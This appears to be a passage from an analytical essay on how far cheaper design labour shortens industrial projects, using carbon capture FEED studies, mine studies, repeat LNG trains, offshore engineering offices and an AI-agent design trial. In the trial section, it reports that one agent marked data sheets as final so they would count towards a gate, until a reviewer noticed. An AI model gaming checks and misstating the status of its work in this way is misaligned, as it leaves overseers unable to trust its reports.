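The San Juan FEED study cost little compared with the expenses it identified. NETL's *Large-Scale Commercial Carbon Capture Retrofit of the San Juan Generating Station* (2022) reports that the pre-feasibility study had estimated the plant's cost at $1.30 billion and that the FEED study raised this by about 20%, partly because of inflation. The engineers also dropped a plan to reuse a 40-year-old cooling tower after finding that it needed about $16 million of refurbishment and over $10 million of water treatment.

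These budgets could not have paid for much labour. Even if every dollar had gone to engineers at $100 an hour, San Juan's $9.4 million would have paid for 94,000 hours, or 47 staff-years, which averages 16 people over 35.5 months. The same calculation gives 13 people at Plant Daniel and 17 at Tundra. A team of 50 could have worked those 94,000 hours in about 11 months, so San Juan's team was either very small or spent much of the three years waiting.

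### San Juan: ten months for a gas sample

Most of the time at San Juan was spent waiting. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was the licensor, meaning it owned the process planned for the plant's core and would design the equipment around it. Mitsubishi could not start until it knew exactly what was in the station's exhaust gas.

*Quarterly Research Performance Progress Report* (Mandelstam) describes delays in testing the station's stack. In the third quarter of 2020, Mitsubishi asked for tests while the station burned the kind of coal it would use in future. The station had operating problems, so the testers didn't finish until late December. An investor's money then came late, so Enchant couldn't pay the testing firm, and the results were delayed. Enchant's founders eventually paid. The consulting engineers analysed the results in early April 2021, but the station's operator still had to review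 them before Mitsubishi could see them. For the first quarter of 2021, the report's entries for civil, structural, mechanical and electrical engineering all read "Nothing to Report".

Mitsubishi received the results in May. According to the next report in the series, Mandelstam (2021), it soon had flow diagrams, a first heat and material balance, an equipment list and a preliminary layout ready for review. The table breaks down the whole study, with later dates taken from the mid-2021 plan.

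| Period | Months | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 – May 2020 | 7 | 20% | Setting up the award, early work on the design basis |
| May – July 2020 | 2 | 6% | Finishing the design basis |
| July 2020 – May 2021 | 10 | 28% | Stack tests, late financing, operator's review |
| May – Dec 2021 | 7.5 | 21% | Process engineering and design of the rest of the plant |
| Dec 2021 – June 2022 | 6 | 17% | Cost estimate and FEED package |
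| June – Sept 2022 | 3 | 8% | Final report |

(The design basis is the document that fixes the conditions the plant has to cope with, such as the weather, the water supply and the gas. San Juan's ran to 125 pages.)

The original and revised plans both allowed about seven months for designing the core of the plant. The original period ran from the design basis in June 2020 to January 2021, and the revised one from the arrival of the test results to December 2021. The completion date for this work and the date of the final report both moved 11 months later. Based on these plans, the study was late because the main design work started late.

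Instant design could have removed most of the two months spent finishing the design basis, most of the 7.5 months of engineering and some of the six months of estimating. The saving would be less than the 15.5-month total, which was 44% of the study, because those periods also included other work. The engineering period included a hazard study and a survey of the road from the port of Corpus Christi, which limited the size of the modules, and the estimate depended on prices from vendors.

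### Plant Daniel: contracts, soil and a two-year permit

Plant Daniel's study had no single long stoppage. The award period began in October 2019, but Southern Company and the government did not agree on terms until January 2020. Southern then needed an agreement with Linde, the capture unit's designer. It also had to choose between two nearly identical power stations. The manager of the chosen station confirmed the site in May. Linde and the solvent maker BASF worked out the main equipment sizes that summer, and Linde completed the basic engineering early in the fourth quarter. The basic process design therefore took about five months after the site was confirmed.

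The remaining 20 months or so went on the rest of the FEED package and on checking it. Surveyors mapped the ground, and a drilling contractor tested the soil on a grid because the layout might still change. Digging to confirm what was buried there was left for a later stage. Vendor quotes covered about 95% of the mechanical equipment cost for the capture unit. Managers and specialists challenged the estimate in meetings, and the government then reviewed the package.

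Lunsford and colleagues blame the nine-month extension on contract negotiations, the pandemic and the time the government needed for its review. They don't list a shortage of engineering hours as a cause, though the pandemic may well have slowed the engineers too. It stopped Linde's team from flying in from Dresden for the hazard study, so Linde held its part in Germany and Southern reviewed the results with the station's staff.

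Faster design could still have let permitting start sooner. The plant would probably need a major air permit before construction, and Lunsford and colleagues allow about 24 months to prepare the application and obtain the permit. That period starts only when the engineers can supply layouts and emissions data. Lunsford and colleagues also advise finishing as much of the design as possible first, because even a minor change can affect which permits the plant needs. If construction were waiting only on the permit, each month saved on the necessary design would bring construction forward by a month, though permitting would still take about 24 months.

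### Tundra: one busy year out of almost four

Project Tundra has the longest schedule of the three, but its spending was the most concentrated. Its award period began in October 2019. Ondrey reports in *Fluor Awarded FEED for Carbon Capture Project in North Dakota* that Fluor, the licensor and main designer, would book the contract in the second quarter of 2020, at least six months later.

Under the cost plan in *Front-End Engineering & Design* (Pfau, 2020), 55% of the federal money was to be spent by the end of June 2020. In the version from Pfau (2021), that share fell to 6%, and about 95% of the total budget fell in the 12 months from July 2020 to June 2021, or 27% of the 45-month award.

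Actual payments may have differed from the cost plan, and some engineering may have continued after June 2021. The team expected to issue its final report by the end of May 2022 and held the closing meeting in May 2023. Still, most of the design work probably took a year or a little more, and the project probably lasted 45 months mainly because of contracting at the start and reporting at the end.

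Tundra also had to reconsider one of its main choices, which was how to supply the large amount of steam the capture unit needs. The steam could come from new gas boilers or from the power station's own turbine. The team based the FEED on boilers because it didn't have firm information about the changes the turbine would need. The boilers turned out to cost much more than expected, and Minnkota concluded that turbine steam would probably be the better option.

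If design labour had been nearly free, the team could have developed both versions and compared them at the end. That might have saved a second round of engineering, though the saving wouldn't appear within the original FEED. Someone would still have had to find out from the turbine's maker, or from tests, what the turbine could withstand.

### When the missing data takes longer than the design

Bechtel studied a carbon capture retrofit for a gas-fired power plant in Sherman, Texas. It used a generic solvent that anyone can buy, so it did not have to wait for a licensor, and it published the whole design. *Front-End Engineering Design (FEED) Study for a Carbon Capture Plant Retrofit* (Elliott, 2022) reports that the study still took 28 months and puts the capture plant's cost at $477 million.

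The bigger problem was predicting how the solvent would behave. No full-scale capture plant was running on a gas-fired power station of this kind, so the designers had little data for checking their simulations, and two simulation programs gave slightly different results. The designers could also only estimate how much a real solvent would degrade, collect impurities and corrode the equipment.

Elliott therefore proposes a small pilot plant on the site. It could confirm the basic performance in 30 to 60 days. Credible figures for degradation, emissions and corrosion would need a run of at least 12 months, and the full programme would last 18 to 24. The real plant would take only 30 months to install and commission from the notice to proceed. If the owner insisted on the full pilot programme first, it would add up to two years that no amount of engineering labour could remove. (Better simulations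 might make an owner willing to skip some of the tests, but they need data too.)

Other sites have the same problem as Sherman. Hackett reviewed the government-funded studies and found gaps in the data on cleaning the solvent, controlling emissions and taking steam from the host station. In some cases the engineers completed a design knowing they might have to revisit it. An owner can accept that risk and build anyway, so the schedule doesn't have to include a pilot plant. The licensors at San Juan and Tundra also had more operating experience.

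### Were the owners in a hurry?

These studies may be slower than a commercial project that already has its funding. Other government-funded studies were also slow. The dates in Sargent & Lundy's *Commercial Carbon Capture Design and Costing Study*, for a coal-fired power station in Nebraska, add up to 40 months over two phases. *Project Delta* (Awtry, 2023) describes a $7.3 million study of a gas-fired power station in California, scheduled to take 19 months. Three days before the deadline, the team had asked for an extension.

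The government paid about 80% of the cost in most of these cases, partly to learn what capture plants would cost, and many of the plants had no firm prospect of construction. Minnkota said in an application for state funding that it hoped construction of Tundra might start by mid-2024. One of the project's sponsors has since withdrawn, and according to the profile *Project Tundra*, the project has replaced the technology in the FEED. Much of the original design is presumably now useless.

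Government support for construction has also been unreliable. In May 2025 the Department of Energy cancelled 24 awards worth over $3.7 billion, including some for capture demonstrations (Carbon Capture Coalition, *URGENT UPDATE*, 2025). A list from the Office of Senator Schiff (2025) includes two capture projects, in California and Texas, that had been awarded $270 million each. An owner who doubts the plant will be funded has little reason to pay for overtime on the FEED.

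San Juan doesn't fit that explanation so well. The station's coal contract was due to expire at the end of June 2022, and the team aimed to start construction by 1 July, but it was short of cash and missed that target. A well-funded owner would have paid the testing firm at once and might have signed the contracts sooner. Design would then have been a larger share of a shorter study, so the shares at San Juan probably understate how much an owner in a hurry could gain from faster design.

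### Copper mines: the drill rig comes first

A copper mine goes through much the same stages as a process plant, under different names. In the scoping study, the project team assesses whether the deposit could plausibly support a mine. In the pre-feasibility study, the team compares mining methods, plant sizes and sites, and chooses among them. In the feasibility study, it develops that choice in enough detail for lenders and executives to commit the capital.

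A long-standing rule of thumb in mining puts the cost of each study at a share of the mine's capital cost. The last column shows the resulting costs for a $3 billion mine.

| Study | Usual share of capital cost | On a $3 billion mine |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 0.1–0.3% | $3–9 million |
| Pre-feasibility | 0.2–0.8% | $6–24 million |
| Feasibility | 0.5–1.5% | $15–45 million |
| All three | 0.8–2.6% | $24–78 million |

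These are conventional ranges, not records of actual spending, so they are weaker evidence than the capture budgets. They cover the technical studies but not exploration drilling, special laboratory tests and environmental surveys, which the owner pays for separately. The feasibility study's share is close to that of the three capture FEEDs, which suggests this level of design costs around 1% as much as the plant in both industries.

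The work that the percentages leave out often determines the schedule. A refinery's designers can look up the properties of the crude oil it will buy, but a mine's designers have to rely on what drilling shows about buried rock. Geologists drill widely spaced holes, send the core to a laboratory and build a model of where the copper is. Then they drill between the first holes to make the model more certain. Under the usual reporting rules, a company can't count ore as a reserve until the holes are close enough together, however good the plant design is.

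Metallurgists need some of the same core. They crush and grind samples to measure the rock's hardness, then test how much copper they can recover by flotation, in which copper minerals stick to air bubbles and rise to the surface. The hardness determines the size of the grinding mills, which are among the most expensive machines in the plant. If the samples come from only one part of the deposit, the mills may be too small for the rest, so the tests have to come after the drilling.

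Meanwhile, environmental specialists record the water, wildlife and air quality before anyone disturbs the site. They usually need at least a year of measurements, because dry-season readings from a stream are a poor guide to its condition in a flood. This baseline survey can run alongside the drilling and design, but the permit application depends on it.

Both industries can therefore have a long front end without much design work in it. San Juan's engineers waited ten months for a gas sample, and a mine's engineers may wait through several rounds of drilling, to find out what the plant will have to process. Faster engineers couldn't speed up the drilling itself, but they could update the mine plan after each batch of results and tell the geologists sooner where the next holes would be most useful.

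Shortening a study could sometimes save a project more time than it takes off the study. High in the Andes, snow can stop drilling for months. Suppose crews can work only from October to April, the next drilling programme takes seven months, and the study that decides where to drill starts in May. If the study takes five months, drilling starts in October and finishes the following April. If it takes eight, drilling starts in January, stops for the winter and finishes in December. Cutting the study from eight months to five would therefore save the project eight months. Cutting it further, even to one month, would save no more time because drilling cannot start before October.

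## Plants built from a finished design

Each copper mine needs its own design because the ore differs, but the owner of a gas plant can sometimes copy an earlier plant, for which most of the design work is already done. Repeat projects are therefore the closest thing to a real test of what happens when design labour is almost free.

Comparing a repeat plant with the first one can overstate how much cheap engineers would save, because the owner also gets things they couldn't supply, such as the true weights and connections of the compressors, operating experience, and suppliers who have made the same equipment before. If the second plant still takes as long as the first, design labour probably wasn't what made the first one slow.

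### Sabine Pass: the copied design took just as many months

Cheniere Energy built the Sabine Pass terminal in Louisiana to import LNG, then converted it to export LNG. Between 2012 and 2022 Bechtel added six liquefaction trains, each making about 4.5 million tonnes a year. Engineering for Trains 1 and 2 took about 18 months, according to *Cheniere Energy Sabine Pass LNG* (Pillai, Buoncristiano et al., 2017), a paper by staff of Cheniere, Bechtel and the process licensor, ConocoPhillips. After that the team followed a policy of "strict duplication".

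Bechtel based even the first two trains on a template that it had built many times, and Cheniere hired Bechtel without competitive bidding. Cheniere launched the project in June 2010, Bechtel finished FEED in 2011, and they signed the EPC contract that December. Cheniere then waited eight months for the last permits before it gave full notice to proceed (the instruction to start the main work) in August 2012. The whole front end took 26 months, as long as the FEED alone at Ichthys. The template was only part of the reason, because Cheniere also already had tanks, a jetty and a pipeline.

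Cheniere gave notice to proceed with Trains 3 and 4 on 28 May 2013. Its subsidiary had to report progress to US regulators every month, so we can compare these copies with the original trains at roughly the same time after notice. "Construction" here means work by Bechtel's own crews and excludes subcontracted jobs such as piling.

| Months after notice | Engineering done, Trains 1–2 | Engineering done, Trains 3–4 | Construction done, Trains 1–2 | Construction done, Trains 3–4 |
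|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.9% | 37.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 14 | 83.2% | 81.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 88.3% | 12.9% | 8.5% |
| 19–20 | 96.0% | 96.8% | 21.0% | 17.9% |

(The figures come from the company's own reports, discussed below, and from four articles on its filings: Offshore Energy's *Sabine Pass Liquefaction Project on Track*, *Sabine Pass LNG* for March 2014, *Sabine Pass LNG* for July 2014, and *Cheniere's Sabine Pass LNG export project progresses*.)

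At seven months, a smaller percentage of the engineering was complete for the copied design than for the original, but by 14 months the percentages were level. Each percentage is a share of that pair's own engineering, so the copy may have needed far fewer hours, though the work was spread over about as many months. The first pair may also have had a head start, since its contract was already eight months old at the point from which the months are counted.

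According to Sabine Pass Liquefaction's *DOE Semi-annual Report* (2014), engineers working on the copies in September and October 2013 were checking vendors' drawings, issuing piling and grounding drawings, and reviewing the 3D model of the power generators with the client. Some documents did come out sooner than on the first pair. The engineers finished Train 3's piping and instrumentation diagrams within five months of notice, whereas Sabine Pass Liquefaction's *DOE Semi-annual Report* (2013) puts that milestone at eight months at the earliest for the first pair.

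Bechtel had little reason to hurry the last of the engineering. In January 2015, the copied engineering was 96.8% complete, but Bechtel's crews had done less than a fifth of their construction work. By that September, engineering was 100% complete and construction was 40.4% complete, according to Sabine Pass Liquefaction's *September 2015 Monthly Progress Report* (2016). Pillai and colleagues say the construction plan and the delivery of long-lead equipment influenced the engineering schedule. The engineers were probably releasing drawings about as fast as anyone could use them.

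Much of the early work went into preparing the ground. Sabine Pass stands on dredged mud, so contractors had to mix cement and lime into the soil and then drive more than 30,000 concrete piles, each 90 to 105 feet long. They were already treating the soil for Trains 3 and 4 two months before notice to proceed. Even so, Bechtel had only just begun the structural concrete for Train 3 nine months after notice, while steel had started going up on Train 1 after seven months. Sabine Pass Liquefaction's *DOE Semi-Annual Report* (2015) lists the first steel for Train 4 in September 2014, 16 months after notice.

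Later, the availability of workers limited the pace. LNG Industry's *Sabine Pass delays completion of Trains 1 and 2* reports that Cheniere expected Trains 3 and 4 to get back on schedule in the summer of 2016, when workers would move over from Trains 1 and 2.

### From notice to handover

Cheniere also built three trains of this type at Corpus Christi in Texas, on a site with no existing terminal. Pillai and colleagues describe the first two as essentially duplicates of Sabine Pass. The times in the table run from notice to proceed (or FID, for Sabine Pass 6) to substantial completion, when Bechtel hands the train over.

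| Train | Notice | Completion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabine Pass 1 | Aug 2012 | May 2016 | 45 |
| Sabine Pass 2 | Aug 2012 | Sept 2016 | 49 |
| Sabine Pass 3 | May 2013 | March 2017 | 46 |
| Sabine Pass 4 | May 2013 | Oct 2017 | 53 |
| Corpus Christi 1 | May 2015 | Feb 2019 | 45 |
| Corpus Christi 2 | May 2015 | Aug 2019 | 51 |
| Sabine Pass 5 | June 2015 | March 2019 | 45 |
| Corpus Christi 3 | May 2018 | March 2021 | 34 |
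| Sabine Pass 6 | June 2019 | Feb 2022 | 32 |

For the first seven trains, copying seems to have saved no time after FID. Train 3 took a month longer than Train 1, and the first train at Corpus Christi took exactly as long. Slow start-up doesn't explain this. Offshore Energy's *Sabine Pass LNG construction progressing* reports that Train 3 was ready for start-up on 13 January 2017 and produced its first cargo 11 days later.

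The last two trains were about a year faster, and quick engineering may have helped. At the end of 2019, six months after FID, Train 6's engineering was 91.5% complete, a level the original pair took 16 months to reach. But Bechtel had started work on both trains before FID. Cheniere's *LNG Annual Report 2017* says the company signed the contract for Corpus Christi 3 and released limited early work in late 2017. Cheniere did the same for Train 6 in late 2018. Counted from those dates, each train took about 39 months.

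That is still six months faster than Train 1, or more if Bechtel also did early work on Train 1. The finished design explains only part of the improvement, because the crews were experienced and Bechtel was building one train at a time instead of two. The pandemic presumably slowed the work, although Cheniere reports that Corpus Christi 3 still finished ahead of schedule.

All six Sabine Pass trains were finished before their guaranteed completion dates, according to Bechtel's *Cheniere announces substantial completion of Train 6 at the Sabine Pass Liquefaction* (2022). This doesn't show that each train was built faster than the last, because the guaranteed dates may have been generous.

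### Cheaper because of the copy, or because of the jetty?

Songhurst puts the cost of the first two trains at Corpus Christi at $1,044 per tonne of annual capacity and the third at $667, which is 36% less. The third train reused a design, but Songhurst thinks the difference arises because the cost of the first two also included tanks, a jetty and utilities. At a new plant, tanks and jetties can account for up to half the cost.

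Reduced engineering could explain only a small part of the $377 per tonne cost gap between the first two trains and the third. Engineering and project management usually make up 8% of an LNG plant's cost, which would be $84 per tonne for the first two trains. If the third train had needed neither, the saving would account for 22% of the gap.

Other US terminals give a rough check. The owners of Cameron and Cove Point also added liquefaction to import terminals, at $733 and $710 per tonne. Both figures are within about 10% of the cost per tonne of the third train at Corpus Christi, although neither site had an earlier train to copy. This suggests that an existing jetty affects cost far more than a finished design does.

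Based on total budgets, Trains 1 to 4 at Sabine Pass cost $611 per tonne and Train 5 cost $844, or 38% more, although Bechtel had the same design and even more practice with it. Timing may be part of the reason. Pillai and colleagues say the notice to proceed with Train 5 did not come at an ideal time for moving the workforce across. Songhurst warns that owners save less by repeating a train if they decide to do so after the crews have left.

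Drawings are just as useful after two years without a new plant, but by then crews have moved to other jobs and suppliers' bulk prices have expired. If the savings from repeating a design shrink when the crews leave, they can't have come mainly from the drawings.

Cheniere's newer, smaller trains at Corpus Christi don't show a falling price either. Bechtel's contracts are worth about $6.0 billion for the first seven trains ($0.86 billion each) and $2.9 billion for the project that adds two more ($1.45 billion each), according to Cheniere. The second contract may well include other work, and prices have risen, so this is weak evidence that copies get more expensive. In June 2026, however, Cheniere announced that the sixth of the first seven trains was complete and that all six had come in ahead of schedule.

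### Guyana: bigger vessels, delivered more often

Off the coast of Guyana, ExxonMobil and its partners produce oil from floating vessels, each with a processing plant on its deck. The contractor SBM Offshore built the first four. One of them, the *Liza Destiny*, is a converted tanker. The other three use SBM's standard hull, which the company orders from shipyards before it has a customer. The *Prosperity* also largely repeats the design of the *Liza Unity*.

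| Vessel | FID | First oil | Months | Barrels a day | Project cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Liza Destiny* | June 2017 | Dec 2019 | 30 | 120,000 | $4.4 billion |
| *Liza Unity* | May 2019 | Feb 2022 | 33 | 220,000 | $6 billion |
| *Prosperity* | Sept 2020 | Nov 2023 | 38 | 220,000 | $9 billion |
| *ONE GUYANA* | April 2022 | Aug 2025 | 40 | 250,000 | $10 billion |

Each project took longer than the one before. The fairest comparison is between the *Unity* and the *Prosperity*, which have the same capacity and nearly the same design. The *Prosperity*, the copy, took five months longer, and its project cost one and a half times as much.

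Much of that has nothing to do with the vessel. ExxonMobil planned about 30 wells for the *Unity*'s project and about 41 for the *Prosperity*'s, and each well has to be drilled and fitted with its own seabed equipment. The pandemic disrupted shipyards and supply chains during both projects. The *Destiny* had the advantage of being about half the size of its successors. We can't tell from these dates how long the *Prosperity* would have taken with a new design, and it may well have been more than 38 months.

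The front end didn't obviously shrink either. ExxonMobil took 25 months to go from discovering the Liza field to the first FID there, and 44 months to reach FID on Payara, the *Prosperity*'s field. The company was developing its discoveries in turn, so Payara spent some of that time waiting. A disputed election also contributed to the delay, because ExxonMobil needed government approval and Guyana had no settled government from March to August 2020.

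The company did start projects in quick succession. After the first two projects, FIDs came 16 and 19 months apart, about half the time it took to deliver a vessel, so several projects were always under way. A standard design makes this easier because the same engineers can support several projects without starting again on each. An owner with many similar projects could therefore benefit a lot from nearly free design, even if no single project got shorter.

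### Barakah: four reactors, eight or nine years each

The Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates has four reactors of a Korean design, the APR1400. A Korean consortium led by the utility KEPCO won the contract in December 2009, when it was already building the reference plant, Shin-Kori 3, in South Korea.

| Reactor | Construction start | Commercial operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
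| Shin-Kori 3 | Oct 2008 | Dec 2016 | 98 |
| Barakah 1 | July 2012 | April 2021 | 105 |
| Barakah 2 | April 2013 | March 2022 | 107 |
| Barakah 3 | Sept 2014 | Feb 2023 | 101 |
| Barakah 4 | July 2015 | Sept 2024 | 110 |

The original plan for Barakah was to have the first reactor running in 2017, after about five years, and to add another each year. All four copies took longer to build than the reference plant, which was itself delayed because its owner had to replace cables whose test certificates had been forged. Barakah 4 took the longest, so the total construction times show no sign that the builders got faster with experience.

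The totals include a good deal of waiting, though. Builders had largely finished Barakah 1 by early 2018, but the regulator didn't license it to operate until February 2020. The new operating company, in a country that had never run a nuclear plant, first had to train and certify its staff. Contractors also had to repair voids in the concrete of the containment buildings, and the pandemic began as the first reactor was starting up. The same organisation had to commission all the reactors, so work on the later ones had to wait.

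Having a finished design helped at the beginning. Construction started 31 months after the contract, which is quick for a country's first nuclear plant. The regulator spent about a year and a half of that time reviewing the construction licence application. It took about as long to review the application for Barakah 3 and 4, even though it had already approved the same design on the same site. Better or cheaper drafting wouldn't have shortened these reviews much unless the reviewers had the same tools and were willing to rely on them.

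### Buying the plant as standard equipment

A company can also standardise the equipment and redesign only what goes around it. Suppliers of industrial gases do this, as do some wind and solar developers. They often have to bid a firm price before they have finished choosing the scope, which is safe only if they already know most of the cost. According to IPA's December 2022 newsletter, fully standardised equipment makes up 60 to 80% of the total cost of a typical project of this kind, and the team finishes the front end much faster than on a traditional project.

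If such a plant costs $100 million and $70 million of that is standard, the team has to define only the other $30 million of work, which covers things like foundations, connections and access roads. The team still goes through every step of the front end, but does most of them one stage earlier and starts investigating the site in FEL 1 instead of FEL 2.

IPA doesn't say how many months this saves, and the saving shouldn't all be credited to design, for two reasons. First, the company keeps a permanent team for each technology, which settles the standard scope and looks for places to use it, so part of the front-end work is done before the project officially exists. Second, the suppliers have agreed to binding terms that take effect if the bid wins. This removes a round of inquiries and negotiations that an owner without such agreements would still have to go through, even with free engineers.

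A standard design can also shorten construction if a factory can build the plant in pieces. At an industry panel summarised by IHS (2016), Samuel Thomas of the equipment maker Chart Industries said that repeatable modules for mid-sized LNG plants could take 12 months off the usual construction period. Thomas's company was selling the modules, so the figure is probably optimistic. But if the saving is even six months, a finished design may save more time by moving work into a factory than by reducing engineering work.

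### What a copy still needs, and what it gives up

No plant is a perfect copy. Barakah's engineers had to adapt a Korean reactor to warmer seawater, which cools less well, and to a power grid with a different frequency. Codes also change, and Songhurst gives the example of blowdown systems, which release gas safely in an emergency. Their design has moved from a prescriptive standard to a more risk-based approach, so an "identical" train built many years later may need a different system.

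A repeat plant also needs new permits. In May 2026 Cheniere awarded Bechtel, which built the first six large trains at Sabine Pass, the contract for a seventh, with early engineering and purchasing to start at once. The new train isn't an exact copy, as it will be larger and come with a new unit for reliquefying gas. Cheniere expects the new capacity by the early 2030s. NewsBase puts the contract at roughly $4.69 billion and reports that key government authorisations were still pending, with a final investment decision expected by early 2027.

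These costs make repeat projects look worse than projects with nearly free design would, because an owner with free engineers could redo the affected parts at once. A bigger difference is that copying a design means giving up improvements. IPA describes a choice between innovating continuously, which makes projects riskier and the supply chain harder to standardise, and fixing one model and improving it only in the background. A company that fixes its model can fall behind if the technology moves quickly.

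Copying a design that fits a project poorly can cost the owner more than all of the project's engineering. A common rule in the process industries is that cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.7. By that rule, an LNG train with 50% more capacity costs 33% more, so the smaller train costs 13% more per tonne of capacity. LNG trains don't follow the rule exactly, because builders assemble them from standard turbines. But an owner who copied a 5-million-tonne train where a 7.5-million-tonne train would have suited the gas field could lose more than the 8% spent on engineering.

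Even if design cost almost nothing, owners might do better to keep the big machines and the construction sequence the same from plant to plant, and redesign only the parts that the site or a new code forces them to change. If they instead fitted every plant to its site and its gas, they would lose the bulk orders, shared spare parts and practised crews that seem to have produced most of the savings at Sabine Pass.

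## What happened when engineering became cheaper or partly automatic

An owner who copies an existing plant gets the design nearly free. Two other changes have made new plants cheaper to design. Since about 1990, contractors have moved detailed engineering to offices in countries with lower wages, such as India and China. In 2025 and 2026, they also began using AI for parts of the work.

### Engineers at a fifth of the salary

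In the early 2000s, an engineer typically earned $70,000 a year in the United States, $15,120 in China and $13,580 in India, according to Messner's *Offshoring of Engineering Services in the Construction Industry*, though pay for qualified engineers in Mumbai was already rising. Contractors mostly moved repetitive detailed work offshore, such as sizing and routing pipes, placing cables and detailing steel.

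A contractor that uses a remote office saves less than the difference in salaries suggests, because it also has to pay for offices, travel, extra planning and computer systems. In *The Hidden Costs of Our Contracting Choices*, an article for IPA, Hamdi puts the gap in hourly rates at about $60, so an hour that costs $100 at the home office would cost $40 at the remote one.

IPA found that 22% of 3,250 projects over ten years had used these offices. Neither Hamdi nor Messner gives the share of engineering hours that moved, but one owner's results allow a rough estimate. Engineering typically made up 16.9% of this owner's total cost for a facility, according to Messner, and low-wage labour cut that by 40%, to 10.2%, on five projects completed between 1992 and 2001. If remote hours cost 60% less and the job took the same number of hours, the owner must have moved about two-thirds of them. The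 same 6.7-point reduction would save $134 million on a $2 billion plant.

### Lower bills, similar schedules

In 2004 a CII research team asked 46 people at 20 construction companies and 13 owners how this kind of work-sharing had affected their projects. (The same team produced CII's *Effective Use of the Global Engineering Workforce* (2006), a 216-page report.) Messner gives their answers, which the table groups into three columns:

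| Measure | Reduced | Unchanged | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Construction cost | 21% | 75% | 4% |
| Engineering time | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Overall project time | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Engineering quality | 18% | 65% | 17% |

Nearly everyone thought engineering had become cheaper, and about half put the saving above 10%. Only a third thought projects had become shorter, and almost all of them put the reduction at 10% or less. On a 42-month contract like Duqm's, 10% would be about four months. These are opinions, and many came from companies that had set up such offices and had some reason to defend them.

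The companies shared work between offices more to cut engineering costs than to save time. When the team asked what drove the decision, cutting engineering costs scored 4.3 out of 5 and shortening the engineering schedule scored 2.9. An engineer in Mumbai also takes about as long to route a pipe as one in Houston. A contractor could use the savings to hire more people, but the new hires would still have to wait for the same vendor drawings. Some contractors instead used the cheaper hours to produce more detailed designs, which they argued would save money in construction.

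So the move to low-wage offices is a good test of how cheaper design labour affects a project, but it is a poor test of AI's full effect, because AI could also make the work faster.

The evidence on rework is less clear. One of CII's respondents predicted that owners would save on design but end up with expensive problems. The owner with the five projects noticed no particular adverse effect on construction costs, though its engineers had to overcome many difficulties working from different locations. Hamdi says the benefits are achievable but depend on the offices sharing work carefully, with detailed communication plans and written documentation.

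Engineering got worse while these offices were spreading. Merrow told Hart Energy in 2015 that the rate of design errors on industrial projects had doubled since 2008 and that engineering was running more than 40% late on average. He didn't blame the remote offices in that interview. Hamdi reports that contractors turned to them partly because developed countries were short of engineers. That shortage could also have caused the errors, and without the extra hours the delays might have been longer. But engineering still ran late with the cheaper hours, and a decade later Mishra put the average slip at about 50%.

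### An ammonia plant for $255

Software was speeding up individual calculations long before the current AI tools. Hart Energy reports that Keystone Engineering used structural-analysis software to halve the design cycle for a small US offshore wind farm, compared with a typical European project. But engineers still have to update everything that depends on the results. In *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) give the example of replacing a pump, which requires someone to update the piping and instrumentation diagram, the hydraulic calculation, the layout, the instrument list and the control logic, often in separate programs. They consider this re-entry of data one of the largest uses of time on current projects.

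AI agents can take over much of this. These agents are language models that can plan a task, run other software and correct their own work. The main obstacle is that agents, like people, can't easily check whether a drawing in one program agrees with a simulation in another. Schweidtmann and Demeyer therefore propose storing the whole plant as linked text files, much as programmers store code, so that software can check every change.

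Schweidtmann (2026), in *ChemE-as-Code*, built such a system and tried it on a 1,500-tonne-a-day ammonia plant near Rotterdam. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. An agent first read short instructions for a task, such as choosing a method for predicting the properties of a gas mixture. It then edited the plant's files and ran conventional engineering programs to do the calculations. A separate program checked the result against rules, for example that every pump on a diagram appears in the equipment list, or that the mass flowing into a unit equals the mass flowing out. It reported each error by file and, where possible, by line, and the agent made corrections and tried again. Another session of the same model then reviewed the work.

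The agents took 40 minutes to develop the concept and about 27 hours to turn it into a preliminary engineering package. The package included a working process simulation, piping and instrumentation diagrams, data sheets, a 3D layout with routed pipes, a draft hazard study and an early cost estimate. The recorded sessions cost $255, about the same as two and a half hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. That figure excludes the session that coordinated the others and Schweidtmann's own time. His eight interventions in the engineering stage included writing the brief, setting budget limits and making decisions that the agents had escalated.

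This is much more than drafting one document at a time, but nobody could build from the result. The reviewing agents recorded 93 findings and sent work back 13 times. They caught some engineering mistakes, such as a designing agent's use of heat-transfer values for gas near atmospheric pressure in a section running at 150 bar. But three of the eight relief valves still had no required capacity specified, and the furnace's data sheet listed a heat duty about 2% below the one in the latest flowsheet, because no rule compared the two. One agent marked data sheets as final so that they would count towards a gate, but a reviewer noticed. No independent engineer has checked the design, and Schweidtmann says the costs are not evidence of how productive the agents are compared with a human team.

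The test also left out nearly everything that engineers usually wait for. The agents could assume values they weren't given, and they estimated costs from published formulas instead of asking vendors for bids. At San Juan, Mitsubishi waited ten months for an analysis of the station's exhaust gas, and the agents would have had to either wait for it too or guess the results.

A rough design could still help an owner drop a bad project early. By the package's estimate, the plant's ammonia would cost €688 a tonne, against an assumed €439 for imports before freight, so on these assumptions the plant wouldn't compete. Barshop, in the same newsletter as Mishra, puts the cost of FEL 2 and FEL 3 together at 5 to 10% of TIC, somewhat above Merrow's range for the whole front end, and warns that owners lose large sums when they cancel a project during FEL 3. Learning reliably in the first week that a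 plant wouldn't compete could prevent some of those losses. It wouldn't speed up the projects that go ahead, except by freeing engineers to work on them.

### What companies report from narrower tasks

Companies have mostly published results for single tasks. Researchers at ABB, which makes control systems, describe a tool for programming them in Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), *Spec2Control*. The talks collected in AVEVA's *AI driven engineering* (2026) include a pilot by AP Consultoria, a Brazilian engineering firm that uses AVEVA's design software. S&P Global reports time savings at engineering firms in an article that quotes the president of Worley Consulting, and NVIDIA describes an assistant that Worley built with its technology. Roland Berger's *AI in EPC how to generate value* gives a consultancy's estimate for writing bids. All of these are the companies' own figures:

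| Task | Time before | Reported change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming the controls for one section of a plant | 1–2 hours | 94–96% less labour | Koziolek and colleagues |
| Modelling pipes in 3D | Not given | 12% less time | AP Consultoria, in AVEVA |
| Modelling pipe supports | Not given | 18% less time | AP Consultoria, in AVEVA |
| Due diligence on an asset | 6 months | 3 weeks | S&P Global |
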